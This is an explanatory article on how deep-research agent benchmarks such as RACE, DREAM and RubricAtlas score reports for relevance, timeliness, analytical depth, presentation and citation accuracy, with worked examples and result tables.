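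Suppose a question asks how remote work has affected office rents in San Francisco, and a good answer needs to cover ten points. One agent writes 12 paragraphs, all on the question, and covers six of the points. Another writes 30 paragraphs and covers nine of the points, but nine of its paragraphs are about other things, such as the history of the city's skyline.

| | Short report | Long report |
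|---|---|---|
| Needed points covered | 6 of 10 (60%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Paragraphs that address the question | 12 of 12 (100%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Average of the two | 80% | 80% |

The total score in ScholarQA-CS2 is the plain average of these two measures and two citation measures, so the reports tie if their citations are equally good. A benchmark that scores only coverage would put the long report 30 points ahead. I expect most people making a decision would also prefer the long report, though by less, because they can skip a paragraph about the skyline but can't easily notice a missing point.

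The conflict comes from how the agent selects material, and an editor could remove it. If the second agent deleted its nine irrelevant paragraphs, it would keep its 90% for recall and get 100% for relevance. Because the relevance measure counts paragraphs, the score also depends partly on how the text is divided. If the agent merged the nine paragraphs into three without deleting a word, 21 of its 24 paragraphs would be relevant, and its relevance score would rise to 87.5%.

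Irrelevance is also harder to define than the skyline example suggests. For the remote-work request, one of RACE's coverage items is whether the report discusses wider consequences, such as effects on transport. But the request is about commercial real estate, so a judge looking for paragraphs that directly address it might flag the same passage as off-topic. People also disagree about how far a good answer should go beyond the request. Hwang and colleagues report that when specialists reviewed cases in which they and the judge disagreed about relevance, they generally treated the difference as subjective.

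Penalty items are another way to discourage padding. In ResearchRubrics, a report can lose points for a tangent, but mainly if whoever wrote the items expected it, so the method will probably catch common digressions and miss unusual ones.

LIFESEARCH has neither a relevance score nor negative weights, so extra material doesn't directly lower an agent's score. Among the 12 agents, those that write longer reports tend to score higher, with a correlation of 0.60 between average report length and score. But greater length doesn't guarantee a higher score, since Hy4 Preview scored 49.7% with reports of about 10,000 characters, while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro scored 43.1% with about 12,000.

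### Reports that are out of date

A report can follow every instruction, stay on the subject and address all the right topics while using information that is a year old. Ben Avraham and colleagues tested whether RACE and their own fact checklist would detect this. They chose 20 questions with fast-changing answers, such as who leads the Catholic Church, and had the same open-source agent write three reports on each. One report used information up to December 2025. For the other two, they told the agent to stop at January 2025 or January 2024 and removed later pages from its search results.

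| Average score | Up to December 2025 | Up to January 2025 | Up to January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, coverage | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
| RACE, depth | 50.54 | 48.78 | 41.68 |
| DREAM, Key-Information Coverage | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |

Removing almost a year of information left the average RACE score for coverage unchanged but lowered the score on DREAM's checklist by more than a third.

One question, for example, asks for an update on TikTok's legal status in the United States and on how close its owner, ByteDance, is to the deadline for selling TikTok's US operations. RACE's items cover whether the report identifies the law behind the possible ban, gives the original deadline and the conditions for extending it, and discusses the lawsuits. A report written in January 2025 could do all of this well, since no item requires the current deadline.

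DREAM's checklist for the same question has 14 items, including whether the report gives the current deadline as 23 January 2026, mentions the joint-venture deal that ByteDance signed in mid-December 2025, and says that ByteDance will keep 19.9%. At least seven items depend on events after the January 2025 cutoff. The older report's score on the checklist fell from 95.83 to 50.00, while its RACE score for coverage rose from 48.61 to 51.67.

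The question about the Catholic Church is an even clearer example. A report whose information stops in January 2025 describes Pope Francis, who died that April. It scored zero on DREAM's checklist, compared with 64 for the current report, yet RACE gave it the higher coverage score (53.80 against 48.29).

RACE scores do fall when the subject is missing. For a question about the authority and funding of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body, the coverage score fell from 54.17 to 40.46 and then to 23.73. DOGE didn't exist in January 2024, so an agent limited to that date had almost nothing to write about. RACE's items seem able to detect a report with little content, but they can't detect a detailed report that is a year out of date.

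The averages are less reliable than their two decimal places imply, because a single result can shift them considerably. RACE's coverage score fell on ten questions and rose on the other ten. The score for a question about the US Bitcoin reserve rose from 48.34 to 79.21, and without that question the average would have fallen slightly, from about 50.1 to 48.5. In the January 2024 column, a report on Sudan's civil war scored zero on all three measures. Leaving it out removes almost half of the fall in RACE's coverage score.

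The two scales also differ. On RACE's scale, a fall from 50 to 45 means that the report earned roughly a fifth fewer points relative to the reference, so the table makes RACE look less sensitive to the January 2024 cutoff than it was. This doesn't explain the result for January 2025, when the average didn't fall at all.

DREAM tested its own method on questions chosen because their answers change quickly. Its checklist comes from current web pages, so it was almost bound to penalise old reports. It is more surprising that RACE's scores changed so little. The older report scored lower on DREAM's checklist for 18 of the 20 questions, so a few outliers are unlikely to explain the drop, but the sample provides little evidence about subjects that change slowly. On the other two questions, about predicting protein structures and the supply of GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, the older report scored six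 to nine points higher. Differences of that size on a single question may be noise.

A checklist of current facts also goes out of date quickly. One TikTok item is whether the report says that about 31 days remain until the deadline, which was correct for only a few days in late December 2025. Someone using this method has to build a new list for each evaluation, so scores from different months are based on different questions. RACE's vaguer items stay valid longer, so they are more convenient for a leaderboard that runs for years.

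Some LIFESEARCH requests set a past cutoff date. Wang and colleagues found that agents, especially Hy4 Preview, sometimes ignored it and used the latest figures, which may be correct today but wrong for the request. An evaluator who builds a checklist by searching the web has to apply the same cutoff, or agents that followed the instruction will lose marks.

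## Judging the depth of the analysis

Most benchmarks score analytical depth as well as facts, because a report can pass a checklist of facts and still lack the relevant analysis. *RubricAtlas* gives the example of a report on an oil and gas company that states production, reserves and costs correctly but doesn't compare the company with a competitor or explain whether its advantage will last.

They define depth in different ways. One of the more detailed definitions comes from Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, which compares agents' reports on listed companies with reports by professional analysts. Between them, the benchmarks' definitions contain three separate ideas:

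- More analysis means that the report has more explanations, comparisons, forecasts and implications.
- Newer ideas are ones that the reader couldn't easily have found elsewhere.
- Valid reasoning means that the conclusions follow from the evidence.

| Benchmark | Name of the criterion | What earns a high score | Main meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench (RACE) | Insight | Analysis of causes, impacts and trends; valuable insights | More analysis, with some credit for newer ideas |
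| ResearchRubrics | Synthesis of information | Connecting findings instead of listing them | More analysis |
| DEER | Analytical soundness | Sound figures and arguments | Valid reasoning |
| LiveResearchBench | Analysis depth | Deeper analysis than a fixed rival's report | More analysis |
| Deep FinResearch Bench | Analytical depth | Causal explanation, counterpoints and implications for investors | More analysis, with some checks on reasoning |

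RACE's depth items for the question about TikTok's legal status illustrate the first meaning. They cover whether the report analyses the legal arguments, sets out possible outcomes, assesses whether a sale is feasible, explains the politics and names events to watch. As with coverage, a report can score well on these items with old information. In Ben Avraham and colleagues' test of outdated reports, the report with information only up to January 2025 scored 60.86 for depth on this question, and the current one scored 53.70. One possible reason is that the outcome was still open in January, which left more scenarios to discuss.

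In LiveResearchBench, the judge compares two reports on five aspects: how finely they break down causes, whether they explore trade-offs and implications, whether they question assumptions, how well they use evidence in an argument, and how much insight they offer for their length. The judge is told to ignore factual correctness and consistency, because Wang and colleagues score consistency separately. This avoids penalising a fault twice, but a detailed causal argument that starts from a false figure can still get full marks for depth. The judge gives credit when a report questions other people's assumptions, which is different from checking the report's own.

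Hardly any benchmark measures whether a report says anything new. Haque and colleagues write that good investment analysis should offer insights that differ from the market consensus, but their grading instructions for depth don't include this. When choosing tasks for DR³-Eval, Xie and colleagues rejected requests whose central findings were already available through a search engine. That makes it harder for an agent to copy an answer, but it doesn't measure how original the finished report is. Judging originality requires knowing what others have already published, and a model given only the report has to rely on its training data for that.

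### One passage, three scores

Suppose a report on remote work contains this invented passage:

> Office vacancy in the city rose from 10% to 30% between 2019 and 2024, while the share of people working from home tripled. Remote work therefore caused the increase. Empty offices will bring in less property tax, so the city will cut bus and train services, which will keep even more people at home. Investors should sell offices and buy warehouses.

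A judge might mark it as follows:

| Meaning of depth | Mark out of 10 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More analysis | 8 | It offers a cause, a chain of effects, a forecast and a recommendation in four sentences |
| Newer ideas | 4 | The downward spiral is more interesting than the rest, but it is a familiar argument about city centres |
| Valid reasoning | 2 | Two things rising together doesn't show that one caused the other, and nothing in the passage supports buying warehouses |

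The exact marks are debatable, but a gap between the first and the last is hard to avoid. The passage looks analytical because it keeps drawing conclusions. Each unsupported one adds to the amount of analysis but makes the reasoning worse.

Correcting the passage could even lower its score. Suppose the writer adds that new buildings and job cuts may also have raised vacancy, and deletes the advice about warehouses. The reasoning is now better, but the user asked for investment strategies, so a judge whose rubric has an item for recommendations would probably deduct points.

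### Setting conditions for a high grade

Haque and colleagues try to stop a confident tone from earning a high grade by setting conditions for each grade that override the judge's general impression.

| Grade | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| Poor | No clear causal mechanisms or assumptions |
| Fair | Mechanisms or assumptions, but no comparison with outside benchmarks and no test of what happens if they are wrong |
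| Good | Explicit assumptions with benchmarks and causal reasoning, but little or no scenario analysis |
| Excellent | All of the above, with scenarios in numbers and clear implications for investors |

In the example of excellent work, a rise of half a percentage point in loan losses cuts earnings per share by 8% and the estimated value of a share from $50 to $44. The remote-work passage would get "fair" at best, because it gives a mechanism but doesn't compare its assumptions with anything or test them.

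These conditions are easier to apply than a general request for insight, and they encourage writers to state their assumptions. But they mostly check whether certain kinds of analysis are present. The judge uses only what appears in the report, so a scenario with invented numbers could satisfy the condition.

Haque and colleagues compared agents with professionals, using two research firms' reports on 25 large American companies. They had four agents write about the same companies in each firm's format. GPT-5 graded depth from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

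| Author | Firm A's format | Firm B's format |
|---|---|---|
| Professional analysts | 3.73 | 2.28 |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 2.12 |
| OpenAI | 2.60 | 2.08 |
| Grok | 2.60 | 2.08 |
| Perplexity | 2.40 | 2.24 |

The table is more useful for understanding the depth criterion than for comparing agents with analysts today, because the agents date from 2025. Every agent scored lower in Firm B's format than in Firm A's, and Gemini's score fell by almost a full grade. Firm A's analysts scored well above the best agent, while Firm B's led by only 0.04. A depth score therefore depends partly on the kind of report the user requests, and an agent that follows a thin template will look shallow.

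A high depth score also didn't guarantee good predictions. Over six months, share prices moved in the direction implied by Firm A's valuations in 53.3% of cases, compared with 83.3% for Firm B. Firm A's revenue forecasts had a smaller average error than Firm B's, but its earnings-per-share forecasts had a much larger one. With so few companies and such a short period, luck could explain much of this. Still, the result fits the distinction between how much analysis a report contains and whether that analysis is valid.

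### Checking the reasoning against outside evidence

DEER's analytical soundness criterion comes closer to measuring validity. The specialist's notes matter here because a judge without subject knowledge can miss a subtle logical leap, as Han and colleagues point out.

Web search didn't improve scores for soundness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.70 out of 10 without the web, 5.14 with search and 5.31 as a deep research agent. The Qwen, Gemini and GPT models also scored higher without search. Han and colleagues suggest that using many outside sources can make the problem and the structure of the argument less clear.

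However, Claude's scores for structure and style fell even more, so search seems to have made the whole report worse, not just its analysis. The tasks also started as difficult exam questions, which a model can often answer without searching. The result might be different for a request about this year's office market.

Ben Avraham and colleagues' method, DREAM, has a separate score for validity called Reasoning Quality. It works in four steps:

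1. An agent researches the request and writes hard, open-ended questions for testing a report's reasoning.
2. For each question, it writes a plan that specifies which chain of reasoning to extract from the report, what outside evidence to find and how to compare them.
3. A second agent carries out the plan, searching the web, research papers or code where necessary.
4. The second agent starts from 10 points and deducts some for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and counter-evidence that the report ignores. Dividing the result by 10 gives a score between 0 and 1.

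For the remote-work passage, one question might be how much of the rise in vacancy came from remote work. The plan could be to extract the causal claim, look up how much office space developers built in the same years, and compare the city with others where as many people work from home. If vacancy hardly rose in those cities, the agent would deduct points for ignoring counter-evidence. A judge without web access could flag that the passage confuses correlation with cause, but it couldn't look up the other cities. Someone reading a report before making a decision can run the same checks by hand on the one or two conclusions that matter most.

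Human raters scored both the questions and the plans highly on a scale from 0 to 1. The plans scored 0.99 for soundness, compared with 0.70 for plans that a language model wrote in a single step without searching. The questions scored 0.80 for verifiability, below the 0.91 for DREAM's checklist of facts. The lower score seems natural, since it is harder to settle whether an argument holds than whether a report gives the right date.

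### A test with inserted flaws

Ben Avraham and colleagues then tested whether the score detects bad reasoning in good prose. They chose ten questions, such as how a 10% price cut will affect an online shop's sales next month and how renewable energy will affect demand for oil. For each question, an open-source agent used the same source material to produce an ordinary report and an equally fluent one with deliberate flaws, including circular arguments, unsupported causal claims, false equivalences and cherry-picked evidence.

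The flawed reports scored about 9% lower on RACE than the sound ones on average, and several scored higher than the sound report on the same question. They scored about 40% lower on Reasoning Quality.

The test is small, but several cases out of ten are enough to show that RACE can score a badly reasoned report higher than a better one, provided the flawed reports really were worse. A developer who uses RACE's total score to choose between two versions of an agent therefore can't assume that the higher-scoring version reasons better.

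The difference between 9% and 40% is harder to interpret. RACE's scale compresses differences. If a sound report scores 50, a 9% fall means the flawed one earned about 17% fewer points relative to the reference. The comparison also appears to use RACE's overall score, which includes coverage and presentation. The flaws were not supposed to affect presentation, so the smaller fall is partly expected.

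It is also uncertain how well Reasoning Quality would do elsewhere. The same team designed the score and chose the flaws, and the two match closely. The agent deducts points for unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence, and the flawed reports contained unsupported causal claims and cherry-picked evidence. A misused statistic or a misread court ruling might be harder to detect. All ten questions are about forecasts or the assumptions behind them, so the test provides no direct evidence about history, law or product comparisons. Planted flaws may also be more obvious than a single weak step that spoils an otherwise careful report.

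The test also doesn't show how often the judge deducts points from good reasoning. On ordinary benchmark tasks, three open-source agents averaged 69, 57 and 45 out of 100 for Reasoning Quality, so the judge deducted about 3 to 5.5 points out of 10 on average. The human raters assessed the questions and plans but not these deductions. A more convincing test would use flaws from another team and have specialists check every deduction, including those from the sound reports.

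### Looking for the analyses that experts include

*RubricAtlas*, from October 2026, makes the amount of analysis easier to measure by working out which analyses experts normally include. Its designers collected 3,079 Chinese financial reports from 64 institutions and sorted them into 99 types. One type, for example, covers the operations and value of oil and gas producers. Language models then did most of the work for each type:

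1. They listed the questions that each expert report answers.
2. They merged questions that are really the same question about different companies, and dropped most of those that fewer than three reports addressed.
3. They described what a good answer must deliver, without naming a company or date.
4. They split each description into yes-or-no checks.

This produced 921 questions and 8,160 checks. One question for oil and gas producers is which verifiable capabilities give a company an advantage over its peers, and whether that advantage can last. Of the 21 expert reports of this type, 14 address it, each about a different company. A complete answer must identify the capabilities with figures, compare the company with named competitors, and give the conditions that could preserve or erode the advantage. A report that uses an industry average instead of named competitors gets zero for the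 comparison.

Suppose each result has three checks. A report that passes all three on capabilities, none on the comparison because it uses an industry average, and one on lasting advantage gets 100%, 0% and 33%, or 44% on average. The developer can see from the separate results that the comparison is missing, which a single mark for insight would hide.

Drawing on many reports makes a large difference. The typical expert report covered only 54% of the questions for its own type, while ten reports together covered 96%. When the designers scored agents only on the questions found in each task's source report, the new ranking of the ten agents had a correlation of just 0.60 with the original. This supports the worry about DeepResearch Bench II's reliance on a single article per task. (The percentages use the designers' own list of questions as the standard, so they don't show that the list itself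 is complete.)

Questions that no more than half of the expert reports address count double. In the main evaluation, GLM-5.3, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored about 67% on the common questions, within half a point of each other. On the rarer ones they scored 51.1%, 47.8% and 54.2% respectively. Scoring the rarer questions is perhaps the closest any of these benchmarks comes to measuring newer ideas, but the analysis it rewards isn't new, because several experts have already published it.

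The designers also tested whether agents could gain points with padding. Lengthening 30 reports by 40% with irrelevant or repeated text had no detectable effect on scores, although the test could have missed a gain of up to about three points. Deleting the passages that answered a question cut the average score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21. The designers didn't test padding that is on topic but adds no information, which agents seem more likely to write.

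A report can pass all these checks with a bad argument. For example, it could compare an oil company with three named competitors that are nothing like it. The designers wrote ten general rules for validity, covering faults such as missing steps, overstated causes and conclusions more certain than the evidence allows. Two judge models applied both the checks and the rules to the same reports. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.71 on whether analyses were present, but their median score across the validity rules was only 0.16. One judge found overstated causes in 1,516 answers and the other in 1,362, but only 567 answers were flagged by both. Because of this disagreement, the designers left validity out of the combined score.

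This result applies to general rules, and more specific ones may work better. A check for named competitors specifies what to look for, while a rule against overstated causes leaves the judge to decide what counts as overstated. The judges also had no web access. *RubricAtlas* suggests writing validity checks for each question, such as whether a growth forecast follows from the inputs the report gives. DREAM already does something similar and also uses outside evidence.

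However, the evidence that DREAM's judgements are consistent is that three judge models ranked three agents in the same order on Reasoning Quality. This is weaker than agreement on individual faults, because judges can rank agents similarly without agreeing on which answers are at fault. The two judges in *RubricAtlas* often disagreed about which answers were at fault, but still ranked the agents fairly similarly by how often they broke the validity rules, with a correlation of 0.53.

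## Judging presentation

Ben Avraham and colleagues define presentation quality as how clearly and professionally a report conveys its information, regardless of whether the content is correct or deep. Benchmarks score this quality very differently. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gives presentation scores for four agents on four benchmarks, one of which the LongCat team built.

| Agent | DeepResearch Bench (readability) | DeepResearch Bench II (presentation) | ResearchRubrics (communication) | LongCat's own benchmark (presentation) |
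|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 51.51 | 86.98 | 64.24 | 74.64 |
| Claude | 51.35 | 81.02 | 53.33 | 53.20 |
| LongCat | 49.96 | 83.13 | 60.00 | 52.99 |
| Gemini | 49.28 | 84.81 | 59.64 | 21.35 |

ChatGPT's agent ranks first in every column, but the order of the other three varies. Gemini's agent is second on DeepResearch Bench II and last by more than 30 points on LongCat's own benchmark. Its reports may actually be better written on some benchmarks than on others because the tasks differ, but the benchmarks also use different criteria for presentation.

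### What counts as presentation

Together, the benchmarks count seven things as presentation. A judge who doesn't know the subject can check part of each one, but how much varies.

| Part of presentation | What the report alone shows | What takes knowledge of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Whether headings match their sections and the order is easy to follow | Whether the order suits the problem |
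| Language | Grammar, clear sentences, defined abbreviations | Whether technical terms are precise |
| Formatting | Whether headings, numbering and tables display properly | Almost nothing |
| Tables and figures | Labels, units, unexplained gaps | Whether they show the right comparison |
| Tone | Slang and exaggerated language | Whether the evidence justifies a strong statement |
| Objectivity | Loaded words | Whether a serious opposing view is missing |
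| Conciseness | Repeated points | Whether a detail that appears only once is needed |

*DRACO* covers terminology, structure, readability and objective tone. Terminology is the hardest for an outsider to judge. For example, a judge with no legal knowledge might not notice that a report called a contract "void" instead of "voidable". DRACO partly avoids this problem because experts write its items for each task, so they can include checks that a fixed rubric can't. On average, 5.6 of a task's 39.3 items cover presentation.

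### A list of ten questions

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, needed a fixed rubric to study how well agents revise their reports. They merged and reworded presentation criteria from LiveResearchBench and two other benchmarks, Dr. Bench and DeepResearch-ReportEval, and added two questions of their own (the third and the tenth). In shortened form, the judge model answers these:

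1. Does the report have a clear, logical structure that addresses the research question?
2. Do the sections build on one another without needless repetition?
3. Are steps, comparisons and similar content in lists or tables instead of dense prose?
4. Are headings consistent in level and wording?
5. Do transitions show why the next part follows?
6. Are cross-references consistent and unambiguous?
7. Do tables make sense on their own, with clear labels and consistent units?
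8. Is the formatting correct and consistent?
9. Is the writing clear and professional, without exaggeration?
10. Do key terms keep the same name and formatting throughout?

The score is the share of questions answered yes. The judge skips the sixth question if the report has no cross-references and the seventh if it has no tables. Almost none of the questions require knowledge of the subject, so the list is also useful to someone checking a report by hand.

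Presentation is less useful for ranking agents, because most of them pass nearly everything. Chen and colleagues tested five agents on three sets of research questions. Four scored between 95.6 and 99.9 for presentation in their first drafts, while their coverage scores ranged from 39.4 to 71.0. The fifth, from Perplexity, scored about 90 for presentation because it consistently failed the question about lists and tables. A single failure lowers the score by at least ten points, so one formatting preference accounts for most of the gap between Perplexity and the others. Perplexity's reports also had the highest coverage and were about twice as long as the rest, but the rubric has no penalty for length.

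Chen and colleagues then asked the agents to change the format of their reports, for instance by adding a glossary or a short summary at the start. The agents carried out most of these requests, with average success rates between 85.5% and 98.5%, but the presentation score fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of agent and question set. Most of the falls were small, and scores that start near 100 have little room to rise. Still, the result suggests that a fixed list can miss improvements that a particular user wants.

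Coverage fell in all 15 combinations, although none of the requests called for changes to the content. In one case, the simulated user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir. The agent's new version was livelier but had lost a paragraph. This is a reason to compare a report with the original after an agent has tidied it up.

### A writing score that includes depth

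DREAM (Ben Avraham et al.) also uses a fixed rubric for presentation. Its Writing Quality score has three equally weighted parts, and a judge model scores each from 0 to 100.

| Part | Items, with their share of the total score |
|---|---|
| Ideas and content | Clarity of the main idea (8.3%), relevance of details (8.3%), information density (8.3%), conceptual synthesis (8.3%) |
| Organization | Headings (10%), grouping of bullet points (13.3%), structural coherence (10%) |
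| Sentence fluency | Rhythm and variety (10%), transitions (10%), readability and flow (13.3%) |

Information density and conceptual synthesis don't fit the team's definition of presentation. For information density, the judge looks for important points that are not obvious, which is hard to assess without knowing the subject. For conceptual synthesis, it looks for contrasts, causes and effects, and themes that connect the points, and it is told to reward "insight, not just content". LiveResearchBench scores similar qualities under analytical depth.

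Together, the two items make up a sixth of the Writing Quality score. If two reports read equally well, but one scores 90 on both items and the other scores 30, the first report's Writing Quality score will be ten points higher because of its analysis. A developer who sees that difference could waste time polishing sentences when the agent needs to reason better.

The rubric also seems to be written for reports with bullet points. Its largest organization item is about how well bullet points are grouped, and several other descriptions refer to bullets or section summaries. A good report in continuous prose has no bullets to group, and the instructions don't explain how to score it.

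Ben Avraham and colleagues compared how Writing Quality and RACE ranked six agents on 50 questions. The average rank correlation was 0.6, so the two methods put roughly 12 of the 15 pairs of agents in the same order. This is reasonable agreement for something as subjective as readability, but both rankings come from language models. Writing Quality was also the only DREAM measure on which three judge models didn't all rank three agents in the same order.

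### Why repetition needs its own score

A report can be clear and still repeat itself. For example, a report on remote work might explain San Francisco's office vacancy rate near the beginning, again in a section on individual cities, and again in the recommendations. A judge assessing clarity could find all three passages clear. To notice the repetition, the judge has to compare them across many pages.

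Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, write that judges often miss subtle repetition when they assess a complete report. They think agents repeat themselves because they rely too heavily on a few sources and reuse the same material in several sections. Their benchmark, DeepResearch-ReportEval, therefore scores redundancy separately:

1. The evaluator splits the report into paragraphs and leaves out the first and last, where some repetition is acceptable.
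2. A judge model compares two paragraphs at a time and gives each pair a score from 0 (almost everything is repeated) to 4 (almost nothing is).
3. The report's score is the average over up to 30 pairs.

The judge has to look for repeated information, even when the wording differs. In the examples it receives, two paragraphs that make the same points about teamwork in different words score 1, while two that both mention the Boston Marathon, one to discuss physical endurance and the other mental resilience, score 3.

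In 2025, Fan and colleagues applied the method to 100 reports from each of four commercial agents, with GPT-4o as the judge. All scores below run from 0 to 4, and a higher redundancy score means less repetition.

| Agent | Average length (tokens) | Coherence | Clarity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.60 | 3.46 | 3.71 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.40 | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.29 | 3.43 | 3.52 |
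| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.15 | 3.50 | 3.15 |

Gemini's reports had the best clarity score and the most repetition, even though the clarity instructions reserve full marks for reports with no redundancy. The clarity scores are too close together for Gemini's lead to mean much, but if the judge had detected the repetition, it should have given Gemini the lowest clarity score.

Comparing pairs also brought the judge closer to human opinion. Its redundancy scores differed from those of three experts by 0.31 points on average, compared with 0.72 for the quality scores, which include clarity. (Fan and colleagues had adjusted the judge's instructions to fit the same 120 reports, so the differences would probably be larger on new ones.)

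The method is better at measuring general repetitiveness than at finding a single duplicated passage. A report with 20 paragraphs left to compare has 190 possible pairs, and the judge reads at most 30 of them. If it picks them at random, it will probably miss a single duplicated pair. Even if one of the 30 pairs is identical, an otherwise perfect score drops only from 4 to 3.87. An ordinary text search would find copied sentences with less computation.

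### What reaches the judge

A presentation score applies only to the version of the report that the judge receives. RACE's judge sees the report without citations, so its readability score mostly measures the prose. That makes sense for comparing how well two agents write, but the user gets the report with citations. If an agent prints long web addresses mid-sentence, its reports will be harder to read than their RACE score suggests.

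Some evaluations ignore visual elements. DeepResearch-ReportEval assesses text and tables but not images or charts. The DeepResearch Bench II leaderboard that the LongCat team consulted in September 2026 ignores images in Word documents and excludes reports submitted only as PDFs. An agent that puts vacancy figures in a well-labelled chart gets no credit for the chart, and the judge may treat the figures as missing if they don't also appear in the text.

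Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, created a dataset called RealDeepResearch to keep what plain text loses. It contains 640 reports in Chinese and English as Word documents, with their tables, figures and layout. Four agents wrote them in response to 40 tasks, each with four versions of the prompt. At least two people scored every report from 0 to 10 on three criteria:

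- logical structure, which includes the division into sections and whether headings match their content
- presentation form, which covers fluency, conciseness, readability and how well text and visuals work together
- bias, which covers one-sidedness, misleading statements and relying too much on authority

Separating bias from presentation form avoids a problem with DRACO's category, in which a neutral tone could help to offset poor formatting.

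Judge models agreed with people less often on these reports than on plain-text ones. Chen and colleagues measured how often a judge and people gave the same verdict on which of two reports was better, or whether the two were equally good. Average agreement was 0.446 on RealDeepResearch and 0.646 on plain-text reports from DeepResearch Bench. Giving the judges a rubric raised agreement from 0.548 to 0.708 on the plain-text reports, but only from 0.418 to 0.479 on RealDeepResearch.

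Layout may explain part of the gap. If the judges received only extracted text, they couldn't have assessed how the text and visuals worked together. But the datasets also differ in their languages, prompts and criteria, and people's overall scores for RealDeepResearch included bias. So the comparison doesn't show how much agreement would improve if judges could see the pages as people do.

### Whether more editing helps

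LongCat's agent writes the sections of a report in parallel, so they often cover the same material. A global editor reads the assembled draft and decides which section should discuss each repeated point in detail. Local editors then revise the sections. The LongCat team's technical report describes a test of whether extra rounds of editing made the agent's reports easier to read.

GPT-5.5 compared the organization and expression of each edited report with those of its own unedited draft, with each pair presented in both orders. A score of 50 means that neither version is better, and a higher score means that the edited one is better. After one round with the original editor, reports averaged 50.00 across tasks from two benchmarks. With an enhanced editor, which also received excerpts from the sources and instructions to check facts, they scored 50.42 after one round, 53.33 after two and 53.96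 after three.

The results on the two benchmarks are opposite, which the average hides. The readability figures below are the team's preference margins after three rounds, converted to the same scale.

| Tasks from | Readability preference | Change in the benchmark's own score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench II | 45.4 | +2.51 |
| ResearchRubrics | 62.5 | +0.09 |

On DeepResearch Bench II, the judge slightly preferred the unedited drafts, although the edited reports scored higher on the benchmark. On ResearchRubrics, the judge clearly preferred the edited reports, but their benchmark score hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the judge's average preference would conclude that three rounds of editing make reports a little more readable, which is wrong for DeepResearch Bench II.

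The team doesn't establish why the results differ. The enhanced editor changed facts as well as wording, and some edits improved one quality but worsened another. In a report on universal basic income, clearer sections on individual pilot schemes earned a point for structure, but the editor also weakened the attribution of some figures, which lost the report more than that point. Some score changes also came from the judge. In a report on hydroforming, a way of shaping metal, most of the facts that gained credit after editing were already in the draft. The test used selected tasks and no human readers, so it is weak evidence about what people would prefer.

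Removing repetition can also create faults. In a report on portfolio management, the editor shortened a passage about a 1992 finance study and referred readers to section "S1.5" for the details. That label came from the agent's internal plan and doesn't appear in the section's heading in the finished report.

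## Judging citations and the standing of sources

A citation check compares a claim in a report with the page the report cites for it. Some benchmarks also rate the sources, because a page can support a claim without being reliable.

### How a citation check works

Suppose a report on remote work states that office vacancy in San Francisco reached 30% in 2024, with a link to a property broker's market review. The next sentence adds, without a link, that most of the empty space is in older buildings. A later section repeats the vacancy figure with the same link, then states that rents fell by a fifth, with a link to a newspaper article. FACT, the citation pipeline in DeepResearch Bench, would process this invented example in four steps:

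1. Extract the claims and links. The judge model finds three statements with links and ignores the sentence about older buildings.
2. Remove duplicates. The two vacancy statements give the same fact and cite the same page, so the model keeps one of them.
3. Fetch the pages, which here are the market review and the newspaper article.
4. Decide whether each page supports its claim. The review gives the 30% figure, so the vacancy claim passes. The article reports that rents fell by a tenth, so the rent claim fails.

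One of the two remaining claims passes, which gives a citation accuracy of 50% and one effective citation.

The sentence about older buildings may well come from the broker's review too, since writers don't normally repeat a citation after every sentence. Han and colleagues found that only 62.5% of the checkable claims in the reports they evaluated had a citation of their own. For an uncited claim, their benchmark, DEER, looks for an earlier sentence that the claim depends on and uses that sentence's citation. The judge still has to confirm that the cited page supports the claim. This method extends the check to about 91% of checkable claims.

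*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule based on distance. It asks agents to write the related-work section of a recent research paper and accepts a citation from the sentence before or after the claim. Every system's score rose as the limit widened to five sentences. A wide limit makes it easier for agents to score well but is less useful to readers, who have to work out which of several nearby links belongs to the claim.

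The last step depends on the judge's accuracy. Du and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 100 statement-page pairs. The judge agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. With those error rates, an agent whose true citation accuracy is 90% would score about 87%, so a gap of two or three points between agents is weak evidence of a real difference in accuracy.

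Unsupported claims are also fairly rare, which makes a judge hard to test. In a set of 100 claims that Han and colleagues had people label, 82 were supported and only five were clearly unsupported. The team therefore added false claims by reversing the meaning of true ones or changing their numbers. The setup they chose was right on 77.0% of the original claims and 88.5% of the altered set. On the original claims, that is worse than the 82% a judge would have got by answering "supported" every time. Part of the reason may be that the judge reads only two excerpts from each source to limit cost. Doubling the number of excerpts raised accuracy on the original claims to 79.3% and the price from $0.95 to $1.28 per 1,000 claims.

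### More citations or more accurate ones

FACT calculates citation accuracy for each task as supported pairs ÷ all pairs checked, then averages across tasks. Effective citations are all supported pairs ÷ number of tasks. Neither number includes claims that have no citation. Ben Avraham and colleagues add them in DREAM's Citation Integrity score. A model first lists the checkable claims in a report, leaving out opinions, common knowledge and remarks about what the next section covers. For each cited claim, a judge then decides whether the page supports it, partially supports it, is neutral or contradicts it. A fifth label, "unverifiable", doesn't count towards the score. DREAM uses three formulas:

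- Claim attribution (citation coverage) = claims with a citation ÷ all checkable claims.
- Citation faithfulness (citation support) = (supported + half of partially supported) ÷ (supported + partially supported + neutral + contradicted).
- Citation Integrity = 2 × attribution × faithfulness ÷ (attribution + faithfulness).

The last formula is the harmonic mean, which stays low when either of its two parts is low.

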